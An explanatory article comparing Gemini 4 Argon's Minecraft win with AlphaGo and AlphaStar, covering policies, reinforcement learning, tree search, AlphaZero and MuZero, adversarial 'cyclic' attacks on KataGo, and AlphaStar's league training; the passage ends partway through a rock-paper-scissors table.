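# Gemini 4 Argon's Minecraft win compared with AlphaGo and AlphaStar

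## The three games and what it means to train for one of them

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Gemini 4 Argon are AI systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) lists both among the laboratory's milestones. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reported that four agents running Argon had killed the Ender Dragon, the final boss of Minecraft, after 27 hours of play. DeepMind trained AlphaGo for Go and AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and each system plays only that game. Argon is a general model that was given Minecraft as a task, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it as a model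 for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense.

### What counts as winning

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 lines by 19. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and the aim is to fence off more territory than the opponent. The game ends when both players pass. Go involves no chance, and both players see the whole board (perfect information). In principle, then, every position has a definite result under best play, and a computer could find it by working through all the continuations, but in practice there are far too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly $250^{150}$ possible sequences, a number with 360 digits. The same estimate for chess has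 124 digits.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings), starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Nobody takes turns, so a player who stops to think falls behind. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so they have to send scouts to learn what the other side is building. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes games of about ten minutes and thousands of actions. Each action specifies what to do, which units do it, where, and when to look at the game again, which by the paper's count leaves about $10^{26}$ possibilities at each step.

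Minecraft is an open world made of blocks that a player can dig up, carry off and build with. It has no opponent, and most people who play it set their own goals. The nearest thing to an ending is defeating the Ender Dragon, which takes a chain of steps that depend on earlier ones. A player starts with bare hands, makes tools, and builds an obsidian portal to a second dimension, the Nether. Creatures there called blazes drop rods that can be made into blaze powder, and other creatures, called Endermen, drop pearls. The player combines powder and pearls into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest stronghold, an underground structure that holds another portal. Setting more eyes into that portal's frame opens the way to the End, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals on tall pillars keep healing the dragon, so the player has to deal with those as well. Faldor and colleagues divide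 the chain into thirteen steps.

Winning at Minecraft is therefore a different kind of achievement from winning at Go or StarCraft II. In those games the difficulty comes from the opponent, and a series of results against people shows how a system ranks among human players. Minecraft's dragon does not get better with practice, and a player who dies in ordinary survival mode can respawn and continue the same game, unlike a player who loses at Go. Killing the dragon shows that a player completed the chain of steps leading to it, in a certain time and with a certain number of deaths, but not how that player ranks against others.

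### How a program learns to play

A *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the player observes. It is usually written $p(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In Go, the policy takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. AlphaGo and AlphaStar both use neural networks as policies. A network's *weights* are the numbers in it that training changes. AlphaStar has 139 million weights, which hold nearly everything it has learned about StarCraft II.

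One way to set the weights is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to predict what human players did. The network sees a position from a game between strong Go players and assigns a probability to every move. The training procedure then nudges each weight in whatever direction makes the human's actual move more probable. Silver and colleagues, who call this supervised learning, write the change to the weights $\sigma$ as

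$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

where $a$ is the move the human chose. After millions of such nudges the policy plays much like the people in the data, bad habits included.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by rewarding outcomes. The program plays a game to the end and gets a reward $z$ of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For each move $a_t$ that it made in position $s_t$, the weights $\rho$ change by

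$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

This is almost the same expression, except that the move now comes from the program instead of a human, and the nudge is multiplied by the result of the game. A win makes every move in the game a little more likely, including blunders, and a loss makes every move a little less likely. A single game teaches the program very little, but over a great many games, the moves that tend to appear in wins become more likely. AlphaStar's training used the same reward, with 0 for a draw.

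In *self-play*, a system plays against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent for the many games it needs to play. AlphaGo's policy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A large part of the method's appeal for two-player games is that the opponent improves as the learner does. Minecraft has no opponent to beat, so self-play has no obvious counterpart there.

*Tree search* means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. AlphaGo tried a move, then plausible replies, then its own answers to those, and judged the positions it reached. This requires a program to work out what follows from each move, which the rules of Go determine exactly. In StarCraft II, much of the opponent's position is unknown, and AlphaStar acted directly from its policy, without search.

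Argon is a different kind of system, a *language model*, which is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It is usually trained further to follow instructions and use tools. Learning to predict text resembles imitation learning, except that the model predicts the next word instead of the next move. A language model can explain how to find a stronghold in Minecraft because people have written about it, even if the model has never played.

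A general model that can explain a game can also play it by working as a *coding agent*. It runs in a loop with tools, writing a program, running it, reading the result and writing another. In Minecraft, one program might send a player to a certain spot to mine all the iron nearby. The model gets back text giving the player's position, health and inventory, or an error message, and uses it to write the next program. The programs control the player through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots. A model's *harness* is the software around it that supplies its observations, tools, memory and instructions. For the Minecraft agents, the harness included the connection to Mineflayer, the game's chat, a store of shared notes and one paragraph stating the objective.

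### What "game-specific" can mean

The labels "game-specific" for AlphaGo and "general" for Argon cover training, interface and built-in knowledge, and the systems do not compare the same way on all three.

The three systems differ most in their training. Game-specific training means adjusting a model's weights with data or play from the game it will face. AlphaGo was trained on human games of Go and then through self-play. AlphaStar was trained on 971,000 recorded human games of StarCraft II and then on games among its own agents. Faldor and colleagues report no comparable training on Minecraft, and their agents stored what they learned during the run as notes and reusable code. But their paper acknowledges that Argon's training data had taught it a great deal about both Minecraft and Mineflayer. A written guide to the dragon fight falls outside the narrow definition because it is not a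 recorded game, though it can still teach much of what a recorded game would, and arguably more about what to do in which order. "No game-specific training" is therefore a fair description of Argon only if readers understand that its training had still prepared it for Minecraft.

The Minecraft agents were not general in their interface, meaning what a player is shown and what it may do. They used Mineflayer, which people wrote for Minecraft. It reports which blocks surround a player, including blocks behind solid rock that a human could not see, and a plugin plans walking routes. DeepMind also gave AlphaStar an interface made for its game, a list of visible units with their attributes, but added restrictions to make its conditions closer to a human's. The agent had to move a camera around the map to see some details, and could issue at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Vinyals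 and colleagues chose these conditions in consultation with professional players, and note that there is no agreed standard for a fair match. The interface matters much less in Go, because a list of the stones on the board leaves out little that a human can see.

Built-in knowledge is whatever people design into a system instead of leaving it to be learned. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the clearest list, for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games. Even that program started with the rules of Go, a scoring method, a network input shaped like the 19-by-19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing that matters. Somebody would have to replace these before the program could learn another game of the same type. The original AlphaGo had more built-in knowledge,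 including hand-designed features of the position. AlphaStar's makers decided that the first 20 buildings and units a player constructs were a useful summary of a strategy, and rewarded some agents during training for following summaries taken from human games.

The Minecraft agents had very little of this. Their instructions covered checking the results of their actions, building tools and recording lessons, as they would for any task, and contained no strategy for the game. But the agents did get human knowledge of Minecraft from their training data. Nobody had to decide which parts of that knowledge would be useful, so it is much harder to list than the four items for AlphaGo Zero.

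### General methods and general models

DeepMind was using the word "general" long before Argon. In 2016, Silver and colleagues credited AlphaGo's networks to "general-purpose supervised and reinforcement learning methods." In 2019, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that they had approached StarCraft II with "general-purpose learning methods" that could in principle apply to other complex domains. Both statements are about the training procedure. A *general method* in this sense can be applied to many games, but each game needs its own training run, which produces its own weights. An early example is DeepMind's DQN, which learned 49 Atari games without game-specific engineering, as Moufarek and Bolton recount. The researchers used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each.

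AlphaStar shows how narrow a system trained by a general method can be. DeepMind used the same method to train a separate main agent, with its own weights, for each of StarCraft II's three races over 44 days. AlphaGo and AlphaStar are *specialised systems* in the sense that each trained network plays only one game, however general the methods behind them.

A *general model* is one trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks without changing its weights. When Faldor and colleagues write of "general-purpose coding agents, not built for Minecraft", "general-purpose" describes the trained agent itself, the same one DeepMind runs for software work, with a connection to a game server added. This is a different and stronger claim than the one from 2019. A laboratory with a general model can try a new game by adding an interface and paying to run the model, whereas a laboratory with a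 general method has to pay for another training run first. The general model may still play the new game badly.

Moufarek and Bolton of DeepMind write that the lab's earlier work showed AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training", and that the newer question is whether it can understand and interact with any game world the way a person would. The Minecraft run does not fully answer that question, because Argon's agents did not play from the screen as a person would.

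The older approach is also more general in one respect. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go, so in principle the same procedure would work on a new board game that nobody had written about, as long as its structure was similar enough to Go's. Argon started with extensive information about Minecraft, one of the most written-about video games in the world. Faldor and colleagues say that their run does not test whether Argon could play a game it had never encountered.

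## 2015 to 2020: AlphaGo and its successors

### Why Go looked a decade away

Computers had been beating the best human chess players since 1997, but before AlphaGo, no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game on the full board. In their January 2016 AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues noted that experts had expected such a win to take at least another decade.

Besides its size, Go was hard for computers because its positions were difficult to score. Chess also has far too many continuations to search completely, so chess programs look some moves ahead and score the position they reach. The score comes from a formula that adds up pieces, king safety and other features chosen by strong players. Nobody could write such a formula for Go, because all the stones are alike and a group's safety can depend on a few stones on the far side of the board. *Learning to Play* (2026),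 a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked.

The best Go programs before AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*. They played a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counted how often each side won, mostly without judging the position itself. Each playout is called a *rollout*. Pachi, the strongest open-source program, ran 100,000 simulations per move and ranked 2 dan amateur on KGS, an online Go server. (Dan are the ranks of advanced players, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals.) The commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan amateur, the level of a strong club player but well below a professional.

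These programs lacked a good human player's sense of which few moves are worth considering and who is ahead. DeepMind trained a neural network for each of these judgments.

### Training AlphaGo

DeepMind trained the first network, a 13-layer policy network, to predict human moves. The training data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. Strong players often disagree about the best move, so a perfect score was not the aim, but Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

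Besides the stones, the network's input included hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to each group and the result of a small calculation about "ladders", a kind of chase that can run across the board. With only the board and the recent moves as input, accuracy fell to 55.7%, so these features helped a little.

DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, where speed matters more than quality. It predicted 24.2% of expert moves and took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

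A second policy network started with the weights of the first and then trained through self-play, completing 1.28 million games in a day. It played against a mix of its earlier versions, which kept it from learning to beat only the latest one. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi. The best previous network of this kind, trained only on human moves, had won 11%.

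The third network, the *value network*, estimates who is winning. It takes a position $s$ and returns one number, $v_\theta(s)$, between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Given the game's result $z$, training changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,(z - v_\theta(s))$$

so a position that the network rated at −0.2 in a game that ended in a win (+1) pushes its estimate up, in proportion to the error of 1.2.

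DeepMind first trained the value network on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new positions. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. No archive of human games was nearly large enough for this method, so the value network depended on self-play even though AlphaGo had started from human play. Training it took another week on 50 GPUs.

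The finished networks were narrow even within Go. White gets extra points for moving second, and the value network was trained with that compensation fixed at 7.5 points. To test AlphaGo in handicap games, which normally drop the compensation, DeepMind used a non-standard system that kept the 7.5 points.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. The search runs many simulations from the current position, each following one line of play into the future. At every position $s$ along the way, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

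$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the imitation network gave to the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of visits to all the moves available at $s$. The constant $c$, which was 5 in the version that played in October 2015, controls how much the search explores. The bonus $u$ is large for moves that a human expert would probably play and shrinks as the search visits them, so further visits to a move depend increasingly on its average result.

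When a simulation reaches a position $s_L$ at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and mixes them:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

Here $v_\theta(s_L)$ is the value network's estimate for position $s_L$, $z_L$ is the result of one fast rollout from that position, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of each. DeepMind used $\lambda = 0.5$, which weights the two equally. The search then includes $V(s_L)$ in the running average $Q$ of every move on the path to $s_L$.

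Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlphaGo is choosing between two moves after 64 simulations:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | $u$ | $Q+u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 49 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.7 × 8/50 = 0.56 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.04 | 5 × 0.3 × 8/16 = 0.75 | 0.79 |

Move A has better results and a higher probability, but the search tries B next because it has visited B much less. If the value network rates the position at the end of that simulation at +0.20 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the mixed evaluation is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.40. B's average over 16 visits drops from 0.04 to about 0.01, and its bonus drops to 0.71, for a total of 0.72. A's total is still 0.76, so the next simulation goes to A. If the simulation had gone well for B, the search would have kept exploring B.

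When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average can be based on a few lucky simulations.

In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo did better when $P$ came from the imitation network than when it came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was clearly the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one, which is less useful for guiding a search. The self-play network was the better source for training the value network.

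Every part of AlphaGo contributed to its playing strength, which DeepMind measured in Elo points. On this scale, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. On a single machine, the full program scored 2,890. It scored 2,416 with rollouts but no value network, 2,177 with the value network but no rollouts, and 1,517 when the policy network played without any search.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

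AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Its first human opponent was Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional who had won the last three European championships. They played five formal games from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo won all of them. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan won two. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, but the informal ones showed that this version could lose to a professional well below the top of the game.

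For this match, AlphaGo ran on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in total. This version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, and won four games to one. The program had improved a good deal since it played Fan in October. A chart in the post *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the version that played Fan at about 3,100 Elo and the one that played Lee at about 3,700. With a 600-point gap, the later version would be expected to win about 97% of games against the earlier one. It ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and the post's figures suggest that it used about a quarter as much power as the earlier version.

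The best-known moment of the match is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Moufarek and Bolton recall that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and that it later led experts to explore new strategies. A program that only imitated people would be unlikely to play such a move, but AlphaGo's selection rule made it possible. A move that human players would seldom choose gets a low $P$ and a small bonus, but if its first few simulations go well, $Q$ rises and the search keeps returning to it. The search and the networks that learned from self-play could therefore lead AlphaGo to play moves that were rare in the human data. One move cannot show how often that happened. AlphaGo also made real mistakes, and it lost the fourth game to Lee.

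### Taking away the human games, the tuning and the rules

Over the next three years DeepMind built a series of successors, each given less than the one before.

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, dropped the human games, the rollouts and most of the hand-designed features. It merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. Its first games were nonsense because the network started with random weights.

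The improvement came from a change in how the search was used. In AlphaGo, the search helped to choose moves during a match but took no part in training the policy. In AlphaGo Zero, a search runs before every move of self-play, and its visit counts give a set of move probabilities $\pi$ that is usually better than the network's own first guess $p$. Training pulls $p$ toward $\pi$, and pulls the predicted result $v$ toward the actual result $z$. The better network then makes the next search better. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity to be made small as

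$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large (its $c$ is unrelated to the one in AlphaGo's selection rule). The network now gets a separate correction for each move instead of a single result for the whole game, which gives it much more information to learn from.

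After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs. Silver and Hassabis attribute part of the gain to the program no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They may well be right. The score of 100 to 0 shows that the human games were unnecessary, but it does not show how much they had held the earlier version back, because the training method and the network also changed.

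AlphaZero, published in December 2017, removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the symmetry of the Go board, which chess lacks because pawns move in only one direction, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. AlphaZero did not use symmetry and had the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the setting for random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. DeepMind still gave it the rules of each game.

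DeepMind tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games, with a minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, but did not play the much stronger version trained for 40 days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's network must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine.

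AlphaZero's short training times became famous. It passed Stockfish after four hours, Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after eight. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Generating four hours' worth of games would have taken a single TPU more than two years.

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. The method was general, but each trained model played only one game. Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" for each game, and none of the three training runs started from what another had learned. The chess network took chess pieces as input and gave probabilities for chess moves as output, so it could not receive a Go position. A common format would not have been enough for it to play Go, because its weights held judgement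 only about chess, such as which squares matter, which exchanges are good and who is ahead.

MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned without being told the rules, so its tree search could not look up where each move leads, as AlphaZero's could. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the lookup with a prediction, using three learned functions:

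- $h$ turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- $f$ takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the eventual outcome, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero searches by applying $g$ repeatedly, so its search tree consists of hidden states instead of real positions. A hidden state need not correspond to any board position. Training only requires it to give accurate predictions of the moves, outcomes and rewards that matter for planning. MuZero still had to play the actual game during training, which supplied the results, so "without the rules" means that it could not use the rules when it searched.

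MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same method also worked on 57 Atari video games, where the input is the screen and players can score points throughout the game. MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best previous system, R2D2, in 42 of the 57 games. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, with little gain beyond about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned predictions may have been less accurate in Atari.

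Like AlphaZero, MuZero had to be trained from random weights for each new game. The main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play for each of the 57 games, or about ten years at the console's 60 frames per second. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per game, or a little over a month of play, and its median score fell to about seven times the human level. The paper does not cover games such as poker, in which players cannot see everything.

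### How simple tricks beat superhuman Go programs

By 2020, Go programs trained by self-play were far stronger than any human. Since self-play searches for ways to beat the current program, it was reasonable to expect it to remove any serious weakness.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that a superhuman Go program could still have weaknesses that an opponent could be trained to exploit. They tested KataGo, an open-source program, rather than AlphaGo. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and it learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, with some additions to speed up learning.

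They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Those rules count hopeless stones that human players would agree to remove. The tactic worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely.

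The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with that restriction in place, and the result is harder to dismiss. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

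This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered the win rate only slowly. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

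The adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it comfortably, yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. A single rating scale such as Elo cannot represent these results, because it assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, then the strongest available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone.

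Neither this study nor its sequel tested whether AlphaGo was vulnerable too. The closest evidence concerns a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that another group's adversary beat the replica in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 simulations per move. People have also used the cyclic attack against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero therefore probably had similar weaknesses. It is harder to guess whether the original AlphaGo did, because it also learned from human games and used rollouts.

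KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried this defence and two others more systematically. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained an adversary and a KataGo network to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each:

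| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks and, in most cases, made the attacks less reliable. They were good at stopping attacks they had been trained on but did not generalise to new ones. Most of the new attacks again used rings of stones, with changes in size and shape that would hardly trouble a human player. One adversary, trained with about 6% of the computing power used to train the December 2023 network, found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games with this trick when KataGo searched 512 positions per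 move.

KataGo's developer had suggested that a network that processes the board in small neighbourhoods might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test breaks down on large rings. But the vision transformer, a different kind of network, has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program trained only against opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents as one possible remedy, but did not test it.

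KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site lists more than 93 million self-play games and added a large new network in April 2026. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo, taking a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the other two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from a Chinese news site, describes the deciding game as quiet, with Shin avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

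Shin won by ordinary good play, and his win surprised people in the Go world, who had thought that even one win would be a success for him. He was the best player in the world, but he needed a two-stone handicap and a limit on KataGo's thinking time. Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

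## 2019: AlphaStar and StarCraft II

### Why AlphaGo's recipe did not carry over

AlphaGo and its successors relied on tree search, which requires predicting the result of each move. In StarCraft II, the result depends on enemy units the player cannot see and on orders the opponent is giving at the same moment. A model of these would be inaccurate, so Vinyals and colleagues left search out of AlphaStar.

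StarCraft is also much larger than Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge et al., 2019) cites an estimate that the original StarCraft offers about $10^{50}$ options at each of 36,000 steps, compared with a few hundred options at each of a few hundred moves in Go. AlphaStar's way of describing actions reduces the options to about $10^{26}$, still too many to list. StarCraft strategies also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the self-play that had worked for Go could continue indefinitely without producing a better player.

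Most earlier StarCraft programs relied on hand-written rules. None had beaten even a strong casual player, although the best could see the whole map at once or issue tens of thousands of actions per minute.

AlphaStar's network copes with the number of possible actions by choosing each action in parts. In simplified form, the probability of an action is

$$P(\text{type}) \times P(\text{delay} \mid \text{type}) \times P(\text{units} \mid \text{type, delay}) \times P(\text{target} \mid \text{type, delay, units})$$

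The network first picks one of several hundred types of action, such as "move" or "build". Then it picks how long to wait before looking at the game again, which of its units should act, and where. Each choice takes the earlier ones into account, and none has more than about 65,000 options (the points on a 256-by-256 grid). The network also has a memory that carries information from step to step, so it can still use what a scout saw a minute ago.

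### Learning from replays

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people, using 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players by matchmaking rating (MMR), the game's version of Elo. The network usually received a summary of the human player's strategy along with the state of the game, so it learned many ways of playing instead of an average of them. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, who are near the very top.

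In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) explains why he had not expected imitation to work at all in such a long game. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that rarely occurs in the human data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If the expected error at each step is $\epsilon$, the worst-case total over $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, so doubling the length of a game can quadruple the total error. StarCraft II games last tens of thousands of steps.

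But imitation worked well. The version that DeepMind later tested against people reached an average rating of 3,699 without any reinforcement learning, which put it above 84% of ranked players. It also beat the game's built-in "Elite" bot in 96% of Protoss games. (*JEV-Star*, a 2026 system that uses the language model GPT-6 for planning, has since beaten the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat, as *JEV-Star* (2026) describes.)

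### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

Next, the agents played each other and received a reward only at the end of each game. Because rewards were so rare, an agent was unlikely to discover a new strategy by accident. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will steer it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to find a long and precise sequence of actions by chance.

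DeepMind used the human data to get around this. Every agent started with the weights of the imitation policy and was penalized throughout training whenever its action probabilities moved away from that policy's. This penalty, together with the reward for following human strategy summaries, kept the agents trying things that people do, including things the agents were not yet good at.

DeepMind also changed how agents learned from a result. In AlphaGo's self-play, a loss made every move in the game less likely, including the good ones. One of AlphaStar's update rules is fairer to good moves. Leaving out a correction for games that an older version of the agent played, it changes the weights $\theta$ by

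$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \theta}\,\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the result that a second output of the network predicts at that point. $G_t$ follows the real game for as long as the agent's later actions are at least as good as its average. At the first worse action, it stops and uses the prediction instead. Suppose that an agent in an even game ($V = 0$) makes a good attack that raises the prediction to 0.4, then blunders and loses. A rule based only on the result would give the attack a score of −1, but this one gives it +0.4 and leaves the blame with the blunder.

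The predictions were much better when the network had information about both sides of the game. DeepMind provided this information during training, where the predictions only help to assign credit, but not in matches. In a smaller experiment, training with this information raised the agent's win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 22% to 82%.

### How self-play goes in circles, and how a league prevents it

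*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that any two-player game of this type can be split into a transitive and a cyclic component. In the transitive component, the difference between the players' ratings determines the result. In the cyclic component, each player's losses to some opponents balance its wins against others. Self-play works if the transitive component dominates, because a version that beats its predecessor will then beat earlier versions too.

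Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, so training ought to make the agent play rock less often and the other two moves more often.

Against a copy of itself, the agent earns an average of 0 with rock, +0.25 with paper and −0.25 with scissors, so training makes it play more paper and less scissors. Once it plays mostly paper, scissors becomes the best reply, followed by rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent ends up where it started.

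A *league* prevents this by keeping old players. From time to time it saves a frozen copy of each agent, and the agents still in training go on playing against these copies. Agent $A$ meets frozen player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $C$, and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. An opponent that $A$ always beats has a weight of zero, so $A$ spends no time on it.

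Suppose the league contains three frozen players, one for each move, and $p = 1$. If a draw counts as half a win, the agent scores 50% against the rock player, 37.5% against the paper player and 62.5% against the scissors player. Under the formula, it faces the rock player in 33% of its games, the paper player in 42% and the scissors player in 25%.

| Move | Agent's current share | Average reward against its copy | Average reward against the league |
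|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0 | −0.17 |
| Paper | 25% | +0.25 | +0.08 |
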